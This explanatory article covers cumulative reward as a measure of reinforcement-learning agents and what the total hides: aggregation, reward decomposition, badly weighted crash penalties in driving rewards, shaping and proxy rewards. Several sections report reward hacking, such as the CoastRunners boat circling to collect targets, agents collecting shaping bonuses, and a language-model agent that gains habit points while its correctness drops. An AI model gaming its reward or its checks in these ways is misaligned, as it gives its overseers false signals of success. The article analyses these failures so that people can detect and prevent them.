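# Cumulative reward as a measure of agent performance, and what it conceals

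## What is cumulative reward, and why is it the usual measure of an agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. Everything the agent acts on is its environment, which may be a maze, a video game, a simulated road or a computer's command line. After each action, the environment returns a number called the reward. Researchers usually judge an agent by adding up its rewards in one attempt at a task, then averaging that total over many attempts. The total for one attempt is called the cumulative reward, or the return. Castro (2025) wrote in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that progress in the field is "typically quantified via accumulated rewards".

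### An agent on a grid

In a simple example, an agent moves around a grid of four rows and four columns. It starts in the top-right corner, and the top-left and bottom-right corners are goals. At every step it moves one cell up, down, left or right, but a move into the outer wall leaves it where it was. Each step brings a reward of −1, even if the agent hits the wall. The attempt ends when the agent reaches either goal.

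The standard vocabulary fits onto this grid. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its action in each situation: "always go left" is a policy, and so is "pick one of the four directions at random". An episode is one complete attempt, from start to end. A trajectory is the record of what happened in an episode, with situations, actions and results in order. (Usage is loose here. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an online introduction to the subject, notes that people often call trajectories "episodes" or "rollouts".)

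The reward function is the rule that assigns a number to each step. On the grid that number is always −1, but in general it may depend on the situation, the action and the situation that follows. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, places the reward function outside the agent even when a robot computes its rewards inside its own body. The reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will.

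For a trajectory τ of T steps with rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, the return is the sum

G(τ) = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

An agent that goes left three times reaches the top-left goal with a return of −3, the best possible from that start. One that wanders for twenty steps gets −20. (Many algorithms also shrink each reward for every step of delay, which is known as discounting; the return here is the plain sum.)

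### From one episode to an average

A single return is weak evidence about a policy. The random policy stumbles straight to a goal in one episode out of 32, since there are two direct routes and each has a chance of ¼ × ¼ × ¼. In that episode it scores −3, exactly like the best policy. What describes the policy itself is its expected return, the average return over all the episodes it could produce, with each episode weighted by its probability:

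J(π) = E[G(τ)] = Σ P(τ | π) G(τ)

Here π is the policy and the sum runs over every possible trajectory. The probability of one trajectory is a product:

P(τ | π) = ρ(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × …

The factor ρ is the chance of starting in situation s₀. Each π factor is the chance that the policy picks that action, and each P factor is the chance that the environment responds with that next situation. The agent determines only the π factors and the test determines the rest, so an expected return always describes a policy in a particular environment with a particular mix of starting points. The random policy has an expected return of −22 from the top-right corner and −14 from a cell beside a goal. If every episode starts in a random non-goal cell, it is about −18.3.

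These values can be found by hand because there are only sixteen cells. The expected return from a cell is −1 for the next step plus the average of the expected returns from the four places where that step may end. The top-right corner, for example, is worth −22. Two of the four moves from it hit a wall and leave the agent where it is, and the other two lead to cells worth −20, which gives −1 + (−22 − 22 − 20 − 20)/4 = −22.

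Nobody can list the trajectories of a video game or a walking robot this way, so testers run the policy and average the returns they observe. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) explains that J(π) is not observable but the outcomes are, and that the mean of the sampled returns is an unbiased estimator of J(π), meaning that it does not tend to be too high or too low.

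The sample mean can still be far from the true value. Suppose five episodes of the random policy last 9, 41, 15, 28 and 12 steps. Their mean return is −21, which is very near the true −22 partly by luck. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual formula for a confidence interval, which divides the spread of the results by the square root of their number and multiplies by a factor that grows as the sample shrinks. For these five episodes, it gives a 95% interval from about −37.5 to −4.5. Even this interval is rough, because the formula assumes a bell-shaped spread and episode lengths on this grid have a long tail. Quadrupling the number of episodes cuts the interval's width by about half, or somewhat more when the original sample is this small.

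"Cumulative reward" can also mean the total reward an agent has received since it began learning. *Evaluating RL Algorithms*, a textbook section, plots this running total over time. The curve's lowest point shows how much reward the agent loses before it starts to improve, and the curve climbs back through zero when later gains have made up for that loss. This measure suits an agent that has to learn on the job. If the agent can be trained safely before deployment, the quality of its final policy may matter most, and the expected return of that fixed policy measures this.

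### Why the field settled on it

The simplest reason for measuring agents by return is that learning algorithms are designed to maximise it. OpenAI describes the central problem of reinforcement learning as finding the policy with the highest expected return, J(π). An agent's average return in a test therefore shows how well it achieves the goal it was trained for. In practice the measure and the training goal differ slightly because, as Castro points out, most agents train on discounted returns, while most reports give undiscounted ones.

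Expected return also makes any two policies comparable. It assigns each policy one real number, so either one policy scores higher or they tie, and the resulting ranking can't be circular. Knox and colleagues call policy A better than policy B according to a performance measure J simply if J(A) is greater than J(B). A list of separate measures doesn't guarantee such a ranking. If one delivery robot is faster and another bumps into fewer doors, somebody has to decide how many extra bumps are acceptable for each minute saved.

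That kind of decision is exactly what return spares the tester, once the reward function is in place. In most experiments the reward function is a piece of code. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the whole exchange with the environment as one line: the program passes in the current situation and an action, and gets back the next situation, a reward and a flag for whether the episode is over. Adding up the rewards costs nothing, and the score needs no panel of judges. Two laboratories that run the same policy in the same environment should agree up to sampling error. All the judgement sits earlier, in the choice of the reward. Sutton and Barto's chapter advises using it to tell the agent what to achieve and never how, so that a chess program earns reward for winning and nothing for taking pieces. (The chapter also states the "reward hypothesis",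 on which every goal amounts to maximising the expected value of such a total.)

Other fields use the same measure or a similar one. Control engineers and motion planners minimise total cost, which is the same as maximising total reward when cost is treated as negative reward. Utility theorists use utility and expected utility, and researchers in evolutionary algorithms use fitness, a closely related measure.

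### Two rewards that read as plain facts

For two very common reward functions, the return needs no interpretation. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox recommends designing for this property, which he calls "interpretable return".

The grid is one of the two cases. Each step until the goal earns −1, so the return is minus the number of steps, and an expected return of −22 means that the policy takes 22 steps on average to reach the goal. A policy of always going up from the top-right corner never finishes, and its return falls without limit, so experimenters usually stop an episode after a fixed number of steps. Mountain Car, a classic test in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, originally had no early cutoff, and first episodes ran to a few thousand steps on average. A later, widely used version stops at 200 steps. In that version, a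 return of −200 may mean only that the car had not finished by step 200, so the average return is no longer exactly minus the average time to the goal.

The other case is a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. The return of an episode is then 1 or 0, and the expected return is

J(π) = 1 × P(win) + 0 × P(no win) = P(win)

which is the chance of winning. A policy with an expected return of 0.7 wins seven games in ten. A small change to the reward makes the reading a little less direct. With +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, as Sutton and Barto suggest for chess, the expected return is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing.

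Papers often report win rates without mentioning return. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022), a survey of research on teams of learning agents, found win rate in 50% of its main papers, return in 31.3% and "reward" in 14.6%. But a win rate is an average return under a reward function that gives 1 for a win and 0 otherwise.

The success rate of a language-model agent is also an expected cumulative reward. In such an agent, a language model reads a task, issues a search or a command, reads the output, and repeats this until it submits a result. Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues (2026) describe a question-answering agent of this kind in *TreeHCA*. A trajectory is the question followed by a series of turns, each with some reasoning, an action and usually an observation from a search tool. An automatic verifier checks the outcome and assigns a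 reward R(τ) of 0 or 1. The training objective is the expected reward, J = E[R(τ)], which equals the probability of success because the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. They also define the value of a partial attempt as the probability of success from that point on.

The identity takes one line to check. Every turn before the end earns 0, so the sum over the episode is just the final 0 or 1. If the agent passes 31 attempts out of 50, the average return is 31/50 = 0.62 and the success rate is 62%. (The uncertainty carries over too. Fifty attempts leave a 95% interval of roughly 49% to 75%.)

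When a program can check the result, reward usually comes only at the end of each episode. According to *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), training with verifiable rewards works this way and typically applies no discounting, but its objective is still expected cumulative reward. Language-model agents can also earn reward along the way. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* attaches a reward to the marker that ends each turn, so the return is again a sum of several rewards, as in the grid example.

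### Four levels of combining

A published score is usually an average of averages, and each level of averaging loses different information. Steps make up an episode, episodes are used to evaluate a policy, training runs to evaluate an algorithm, and tasks to evaluate how widely the algorithm works.

The total reward doesn't show what happened during the episode. An agent on the grid could get a return of −20 by wandering about, or by pushing against the wall for seventeen steps and then walking straight to the goal.

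An average over episodes does not show how much the episodes vary. The random policy's −22 averages lucky three-step episodes with others several times as long.

Results vary between training runs because learning is partly random. Training twice with the same algorithm and settings but different random numbers produces two different policies. Patterson and colleagues compare the agent to an individual rat in a maze and the algorithm, with its settings fixed, to the subspecies. An average over runs describes the algorithm and may not match any single agent. When they trained 1,000 agents on Mountain Car with DQN, an algorithm best known for learning Atari games, the mean return was about −425. The most likely result for any one agent was about −450, and some agents reached −250. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did 100 training runs on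 each of 59 simulated control tasks. On one of them, swinging a pendulum upright, about 30% of the runs with the popular algorithm PPO failed, scoring near 0 on a scale that goes up to 1,000.

*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) distinguishes variation between training runs from variation between repeated attempts by one fixed policy. Variation between runs matters to whoever trains the agent, while a user who gets one trained policy is affected by the variation between its attempts.

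Combining scores from different tasks hides which tasks the agent is good at. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and Castro, 2021) reports that most published results on deep reinforcement learning benchmarks compare a mean or median score across a whole suite. Castro compared DQN with a successor, Rainbow, on different subsets of Atari games and found that which agent ranked higher could depend on the games chosen.

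*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), a benchmark in which teams of agents fight simulated battles, aggregates results at several levels. It records each battle only as a win or a failure to win. Thirty-two battles give a win percentage for one training run, and the median over five runs gives one point on the published curve, so each point summarizes 160 battles. Language-model benchmarks often aggregate differently. A benchmark that poses 500 problems once each combines episodes and tasks in a single average, and if the developer has trained only one model, there are no training runs to average over.

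## What is lost when the rewards of one episode are added up?

Many trajectories share the same return, because a return is a single number and a trajectory may have hundreds of steps. On the four-by-four grid, billions of different trajectories have a return of −20. This is not a problem if only the number of moves matters.

It matters more when the reward has several terms. Suppose an attempt earns K separate rewards, r₁ to r_K, and the designer adds them up with weights w₁ to w_K. Every combination that satisfies

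w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K = s

gets the score s, however much of one reward the agent gave up for another. With three terms, these combinations lie on a flat plane in space. The score identifies the plane but not the position on it. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to write image captions, proves that this loss carries over into learning. If a common training method adds the rewards before comparing attempts, it learns from the sum alone and discards all information about the trade-offs.

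The sum leaves out which events happened, when they happened, and how far the agent got.

### A crash priced in seconds

Knox gives a small example in which gains cancel a harm. A car earns +1 for each of four stretches of progress and then −1 for crashing, so its return is 3. A car that drives three stretches without crashing also gets 3, and a car that stays parked gets 0.

A published reward shows the same thing with realistic numbers. Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2017), in *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car to cross junctions that have no traffic lights. The car loses 0.01 at every step, loses 10 if it collides and gains 1 if it arrives. A step lasts 0.2 seconds, and an episode ends on arrival, on collision or after 100 steps. Averaged over episodes, the return is

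J = P(arrival) − 10 × P(collision) − 0.01 × (mean number of steps)

Imagine a slow car that never crashes and always arrives on the hundredth step. Its expected return is 1 − 1 = 0. Now imagine a fast car whose episodes all last 20 steps. It crashes with probability p and otherwise arrives, so its expected return is

J = (1 − p) − 10p − 0.2 = 0.8 − 11p

This is also 0 if p is 0.8/11, or about 7.3%, so a car that crashes on about one trip in fourteen has the same expected return as a car that never crashes.

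They tie because the reward treats a crash as equivalent to a fixed amount of lost time. A crash subtracts 10 points and forfeits the 1 point for arriving. At 0.01 per step, those 11 points are worth 1,100 steps, or 220 seconds. The fast car saves 16 seconds per trip compared with the slow one, so after just under fourteen trips it has saved enough time to offset a collision. Readers can calculate this trade-off from the three weights, but not from the total.

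These two cars are imaginary, but the study's own results show a similar trade-off.

In the harder setting of the test with hidden traffic, parked obstacles blocked the view, traffic was denser and each trial had a limit of 60 seconds. When the obstacles were 30 metres long, a car following a hand-written safety rule never collided. It arrived in 84.1% of trials, taking 28.6 seconds on average, and ran out of time in the rest. One of the cars with a learned policy arrived in 92.6% of trials and took 9.6 seconds, but collided in 7.3%.

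Isele and colleagues published these percentages and times rather than returns, but the returns can be estimated from their reward function. If the learned car's crashes come about as late as its arrivals, it gets about −0.29, compared with about −0.84 for the rule-based car. Even if every crash came in the last second of the time limit, the learned car would get −0.47, which is still the higher return despite the crashes.

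### Keeping the terms apart

A tester can easily avoid this kind of cancellation by keeping a separate total for each term of the reward and reporting them all, a practice known as reward decomposition. Because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, the tester can still get the expected return by adding the averages of the separate totals.

| Car | Arrivals per 100 trials | Collisions per 100 trials | Mean steps | Expected return |
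|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (imagined) | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Fast (imagined) | 92.7 | 7.3 | 20 | 0 |
| Rule-based, 30 m obstacles | 84.1 | 0 | 168 | −0.84 |
| Learned, 30 m obstacles | 92.6 | 7.3 | 48 | −0.29 |

A reader who thinks a crash is far worse than a 220-second delay can now reject the learned car without rerunning anything.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), is the main early work on decomposing rewards to explain agents. Other researchers had already split rewards to speed up learning, and *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, by a partly overlapping group (Erwig, Fern and colleagues), had used named reward types to explain the choices of programs that learn. Many rewards come with such types built in. For example, the reward for OpenAI's agents in the video game Dota 2 adds up more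 than ten quantities, such as kills, deaths and net worth.

Juozapaitis and colleagues wanted to explain single decisions. Their agents predict the discounted return that will follow from each available action. In the decomposed version, the agent makes a separate prediction for each reward type, and the explanation of a choice lists the differences between the predictions for two actions. Suppose that pulling out now, rather than waiting, saves a car 30 steps on average and raises its chance of a crash by two percentage points. Ignoring discounting, the differences under the junction reward are +0.30 for time, −0.20 for collisions and −0.02 for arrivals. The total of +0.08 shows only that pulling out scores higher, while the list shows that the car pulls out because the time saved outweighs the added danger.

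For rewards with many types, they also defined a shorter explanation, which gives only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. In the junction example, time alone is enough, since its advantage of 0.30 is greater than the total disadvantage of 0.22.

The separate predictions must all describe the same future, but an earlier method learned each one as if all later actions would serve only that reward type. In a small grid world with gold, treasure, monsters and cliffs, an agent trained this way stood directly below the treasure and walked into a wall until the episode ended. The mistake was visible in the separate predictions. The gold prediction was calculated as if the agent would fetch the gold later, and the treasure prediction as if it would take the treasure, so any move that delayed the ending looked better than it was. Juozapaitis and colleagues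 instead chose the next action by its total predicted reward and updated every prediction for that same action. They proved that the predictions converge to the correct values in worlds small enough to store in a table.

The most useful finding came from Lunar Lander, a simulation in which an agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it. The reward includes +100 for a safe landing, −100 for a crash, penalties for using fuel, and shaping rewards. Shaping rewards are extra rewards meant to guide learning, given for things like low speed and closeness to the pad. The agents landed safely and consistently, so nothing in their results looked wrong. But decomposing the reward showed that their choices depended almost entirely on the shaping rewards. The crash penalty had hardly any influence, even near the pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most. These case studies covered two small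 environments and were meant for expert users. They show that decomposition can expose a problem, but not how often it will.

More recently, *TalkToAgent* (2025) automated the splitting. It gives a language model the code of a controller's reward function and asks for a new version that returns each component separately, with a short name.

The same loss occurs in language-model training. Some popular methods score a group of answers to one question, subtract the group's average from each score and divide by the group's spread. *GDPO* (2026) works through a case with two answers and two possible rewards. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns a single reward, the totals are 0 and 1. If the better answer earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2. After scaling, both pairs become −0.71 and +0.71, so earning both rewards brings no more credit than earning one. GDPO's method scales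 each reward separately before adding them, so the answer that earns both gets +1.41.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of training agents, describes a reward that added together points for a correct answer and points for good working habits, such as low cost and no redundant steps. The model could earn each component independently. Since it's often easier to look like a good agent than to be right, a model can gain points for its habits while giving fewer correct answers. The total may keep rising, and only a separate record of correctness would show the decline.

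Decomposition can't show anything that the reward doesn't measure. Isele and colleagues also recorded how long other cars had to brake. In their right-turn test without obstacles, other cars braked for an average of 0.31 seconds with the rule-based car and 0.88 seconds with one of the learned cars. The reward has no term for braking by other drivers, so the decomposed return would omit it too.

### Waiting at the line or in the road

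The sum of an episode's rewards doesn't depend on the order in which they came. For example, a car that arrives safely after 60 steps gets a return of 0.4. It may have waited at the stop line for 40 steps (eight seconds) and then crossed in 20, or it may have pulled out, stood across a lane of traffic for 40 steps and then driven on. Breaking the return down into arrivals, collisions and steps doesn't reveal the difference either, because all three are the same in both cases.

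Timing matters most around an irreversible decision. One of the agents in the junction study could only choose between waiting and going, and once it chose to go, it couldn't stop. From then on it could no longer avoid a bad gap in the traffic by waiting, yet each step lowers the total reward by 0.01 both before and after the decision.

A discounted total depends on when rewards arrive, but that timing can't be recovered from it. According to Knox and colleagues, the junction agents trained with a discount factor of 0.99. At that rate, a reward of 1 now counts the same as a reward of 2 about 69 steps later, so episodes with different rewards at different times can have the same total. To see when rewards arrived, a tester has to keep them in order, for instance by plotting the running total over the episode.

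### Nearly finished and never started

When a language-model agent's only reward is a final 0 or 1, breaking down the total or plotting it over time reveals nothing more about the episode. An agent that does nothing gets 0, and so does one that completes nine-tenths of the work but fails the last check.

Milestone or progress scores give credit for the parts. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, set agents 46 long jobs on a computer's command line, such as repairing a data pipeline or reproducing a published experiment. They split each job into K subtasks and scored each one from 0 to 1. The score for the job is the weighted average

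R = (w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K)

usually with equal weights. They counted a job as solved if R was at least 0.95.

Seventeen models attempted each job once, for a total of 782 runs. Of these, 50 passed, 241 scored below 0.05, meaning they made almost no progress, and 491 scored between 0.05 and a pass. Pass/fail scoring would have given those 491 runs the same 0 as the 241. One model, Kimi K2.6, solved no jobs but came close on five, with a best score of 0.94.

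The gap between pass/fail and partial-credit scores is also large in the extended version, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). In thirty of its tasks, an agent must rebuild a scientific or engineering program from examples of what the program does. Across 15 models, the average score on these tasks is 0.221 with pass/fail scoring and 0.653 with partial credit. About half of these models were also tested on the original version.

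The value of that 0.653 depends on the subtasks. A program that is two-thirds rebuilt may save an engineer a day or be useless. Benchmark designers also have to choose checks that an agent can't pass without doing the work. In the original benchmark, Li and colleagues gave most of the weight to hidden, harder cases and little to the checks that agents could see. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 office and professional jobs with about 27 checkpoints each, describes how a check can fail. If the task is to find the shortest walking route and the checker looks only at the places along the way, a driving route may earn credit.

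Partial credit and completion rates can also rank agents differently. On OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 earned nearly the same partial credit, 49.5% and 48.9%, but Opus 4.7 finished 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 finished 13.0%. A user who needs finished work couldn't see that difference from the partial scores alone, which is a good reason to publish both, as OSWorld 2.0 does.

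A progress score is itself a sum, so it can hide setbacks. *ProCredit* (2026) starts from the observation that the checks which decide final success can also run on the unfinished work. It reruns them after every turn and rewards the agent for the change in progress. If pₜ is the progress after turn t, these rewards add up to

(p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (p_T − p_{T−1}) = p_T − p₀

Gains and losses within the episode cancel, so an agent that climbs from 0 to 0.8 and then overwrites some of its own work, ending at 0.5, gets the same total as one that rises steadily to 0.5.

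This happens in practice, but not very often. In the extended benchmark, Li and colleagues ran the checks every 30 minutes during three-hour attempts. They found 65 runs that ended more than 0.05 below their score at the half-hour or one-hour mark, mostly in games and puzzles, where a later move can ruin an earlier position. Late gains were more common. Of the solved tasks, 42% were still unsolved after an hour, and with a one-hour limit Tencent's model hy4 would have ranked ninth instead of fourth.

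The timing of progress is also useful for training. On AppWorld, a test environment for agents that use tools, agents trained with ProCredit's method completed more tasks than agents trained on final outcomes alone. With a model of 4 billion parameters, the method beat the best outcome-only method by 4.1 percentage points. The gain came from crediting progress to the turn in which the agent made it, since adding the final progress score to each attempt's total brought no improvement.

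## How much does the total depend on the way the reward was designed?

In the junction study, a crash reduced the return as much as 220 seconds of delay did, because the designers had chosen the weights −10, 1 and −0.01. With other weights, the same cars would have ranked differently. Few tasks come with a correct set of weights, so the return depends on the designers' choices. They make many of those choices to help the agent learn rather than to measure how well it does.

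### A crash that outscores a parked car

Knox and colleagues audited these choices in research on self-driving cars. They collected 19 papers published between 2017 and 2020 and studied ten closely, usually with help from the papers' authors. They needed the help because only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, step length and rules for ending an episode, so readers of the other nine could not have worked out exactly what a return meant.

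The simplest test in the audit compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would choose the parked car. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten reward functions (in the tenth task, a crash appeared to be impossible), and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return.

The 2017 reward for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, is one of the seven. It gave 1 point for each metre of progress and deducted 0.00002 points for a total wreck. On a one-kilometre route, Knox and colleagues estimate a return of 1,003 for a successful drive, 501 for the drive that crashes halfway and 0 for the parked car. A penalty can only be judged against the points the rest of the reward gives over a whole episode. Another reward deducted 100 points for hitting a vehicle, but ten times a second it also added the car's speed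 in kilometres per hour to the total. At 60 km/h, the car regained those 100 points in less than a fifth of a second, and the drive with the crash ended with about 16,900 points.

These returns are estimates, because Knox and colleagues had to assume route lengths and speeds. They also added up rewards without discounting, although nearly all the agents had trained with discounted rewards. One of the seven papers was about a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply, which leaves six out of eight. The audit is also several years old and covers published research rather than the rewards that car companies use.

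### The break-even crash rate

Two reward functions passed the test, and one of them was the junction reward. Passing only means that a certain crash scores below staying parked. A real driver takes a small risk of a crash on every trip, so Knox and colleagues also calculated how likely success must be before driving scores as well as not driving. If p is the probability of success, the two options tie when

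G(idle) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

which gives

p = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

The indifference point is the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked have the same expected reward. In a lecture example by Knox, a successful trip returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. Then 0 = 10p − 50(1 − p), so p = 5/6, or five successful trips for every crash. Assuming the crash happens halfway through a sixth trip, the car covers 5.5 trip lengths per crash, or 55 km if a trip is 10 km long. Any car that drives farther than that per crash scores higher than a parked one.

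For the junction reward, the three returns are roughly 0.8, −1 and −10.1, which give p = 0.83 and about 5.6 trip lengths per crash. A crossing is only about 20 metres long, so the break-even point is about one crash every 110 metres. The other reward that passed, from a study of driving through crowds, breaks even at about one crash per kilometre.

Knox and colleagues compared these distances with police-reported crashes in the United States. Among the age groups they looked at, drivers aged 16 and 17 crash most often per kilometre, and they assumed that being drunk multiplies that risk by 37. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk driver of that age and still score as well as a parked car.

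The comparison is rough because junctions and crowds are among the most dangerous places to drive, while the human figures average over all kinds of roads and omit unreported crashes. But the difference is a factor of 2,000, so even a large error is unlikely to erase it.

The break-even point can also move when the reward function stays the same. A car that never enters the junction loses 0.01 per step until time runs out, which totals 1 point with the 20-second limit that Knox and colleagues assumed, but 3 points with the 60-second limit of the hidden-traffic tests. The larger penalty for waiting makes a crash less bad by comparison. If the other two returns stay the same, p falls from 0.83 to 0.65, and the distance per crash falls by more than half.

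Knox and colleagues suggest that designers could choose better weights by expressing everything in money. Fuel, repairs and delays already have prices, and governments put a value on small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. Knox and colleagues knew of no driving project that had trained an agent on such a measure.

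Small crash penalties do have a practical advantage, though. A beginner crashes constantly, and if the penalty is too large, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but point out that a penalty suited to a beginner is too small for a skilled driver. They propose starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its true value. Both methods help the learner without changing the reward used to measure driving.

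### Guidance mixed into the measure

Most of the audited papers did not make that separation. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 included shaping rewards. Some rewarded the car for overtaking or for keeping its distance from other vehicles, and others penalized it for changing lanes, for steering away from straight ahead or for having its turn signal on. These are hints about how to drive, and each is sometimes wrong. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

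Knox and colleagues studied eight of the 13 papers closely. None of the eight described its shaping separately from its true reward, the part that measures what the designer wants. Only one discussed the possible harm of shaping. In that paper, Jaritz and colleagues rewarded a racing car partly for staying close to the middle of the track, and they acknowledged that this kept it from finding the best racing line.

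In the four-by-four grid, a shaped return can rise while the result gets worse. Suppose the designer keeps the true reward of −1 per step and adds 3 points for every step that brings the agent closer to the nearest goal. From the top-right corner, the direct route earns 2 points per step, or 6 in total. An agent that alternates between stepping left and right for 100 steps never reaches a goal, but it earns 2 points on each step left and loses only 1 on each step right. Its shaped return is 50, while its true return is −100.

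The fix is to take the bonus back whenever the agent undoes its progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the general form. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

On the grid, the potential can be −3 times the distance to the nearest goal. Without discounting (γ = 1), a step closer then adds 3 to the reward and a step away subtracts 3, so pacing back and forth earns no shaping reward overall. As in the progress scores, the intermediate values cancel, so an episode's shaping rewards add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. Every episode that starts in the corner and reaches a goal therefore gains exactly 9 points. Returns of −3 and −20 become 6 and −11, and the episodes keep the same order.

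Ng and colleagues proved that shaping of this form never changes which policies are best, and that any other added reward may do so unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) extended the guarantee to the ranking of all policies, provided that they all start from the same mix of situations and that episodes are never cut short.

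Both conditions matter for anyone who reads a shaped return as a score. Shaping adds only 3 points instead of 9 when the agent starts next to a goal, so returns from different starting cells are no longer comparable. Scores are also misleading if the experimenter stops every episode after 100 steps. An agent that ends up beside the goal then gets −94, and one that never leaves the corner gets −100. The difference may be useful for training, but both agents have failed and have a true return of −100.

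Knox therefore recommends writing the true reward first, keeping any shaping in a separate function, and plotting both returns over the course of training. If the shaped return rises while the true return stays flat or falls, the agent is learning to collect the shaping rewards, which a single combined curve can't show. Collision counts alone can't show whether an agent crashes because it learned badly or because crashing brought a higher return. Only three of the eight papers reported return, so readers of the other five couldn't tell which was the case.

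### Where a proxy stops tracking the goal

A designer can't plot the true return if no one has written down the true reward. Often the only reward available is a proxy, a score that usually correlates with the real goal and is easier to measure.

In the best-known example, from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for getting round it, but OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but on average it scored 20% more than human players. The points came from the game, not from OpenAI, but DeepMind (2020) still classes the targets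 as shaping rewards, which makes sense because they lie along the route.

The score was probably a fair guide to progress for people trying to win the race. It failed in a part of the game where they had no reason to linger. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes this kind of failure mathematically, building on a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. It starts from a reference policy whose behaviour is already known, and defines r as the correlation between proxy and true reward over the situations and actions that occur under that policy. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy gets a lower true return than the reference policy.

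Suppose both rewards are scaled so that they have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Let g be the new policy's average proxy reward per step, with later steps discounted. Liu and colleagues prove that its gain in true reward is at least

r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

Here χ² measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions differs from the reference policy's. With a strong correlation of r = 0.9 and a proxy gain of g = 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.46 if χ² is 2. If χ² is 10, the lower bound is −0.41, so the true reward may have fallen even though the proxy gain is the same. If the new policy does things that never happen under the reference policy, as the boat probably did in the lagoon, the correlation guarantees nothing about the true reward.

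Liu and colleagues used this worst case as a training objective, which rewards an agent for proxy reward but penalises it for moving away from familiar behaviour. In five test environments, their agents had better worst-case returns than agents trained with an earlier method of the same kind. The result also matters for testing, because a high correlation between score and goal in earlier agents is weak evidence that the two will correlate in an agent that behaves in a new way.

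### Tuning the reward until the agent works

Designers usually find their rewards by trial and error. They write a reward function, train an agent, look at what it does, change the reward's weights and try again. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way, and so had 92% of the 24 experts surveyed by Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*.

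Booth and colleagues studied the consequences in a small grid world called Hungry-Thirsty, which has food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only if it is at the food and not thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry.

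A reward function for this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues let each number take one of nine values between −1 and 1 and removed the obviously wrong reward functions, which left 5,196. They trained ten agents with each one and ranked the reward functions by the true score the agents accumulated during training. Then they changed one setting of the learning algorithm, such as the discount factor, and ranked the reward functions again. They also compared four learning algorithms, using 107 reward functions written by experts.

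They measured the agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ. Leaving ties aside, this is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated rankings.

| What changed | Reward functions | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
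| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, the other five pairs | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

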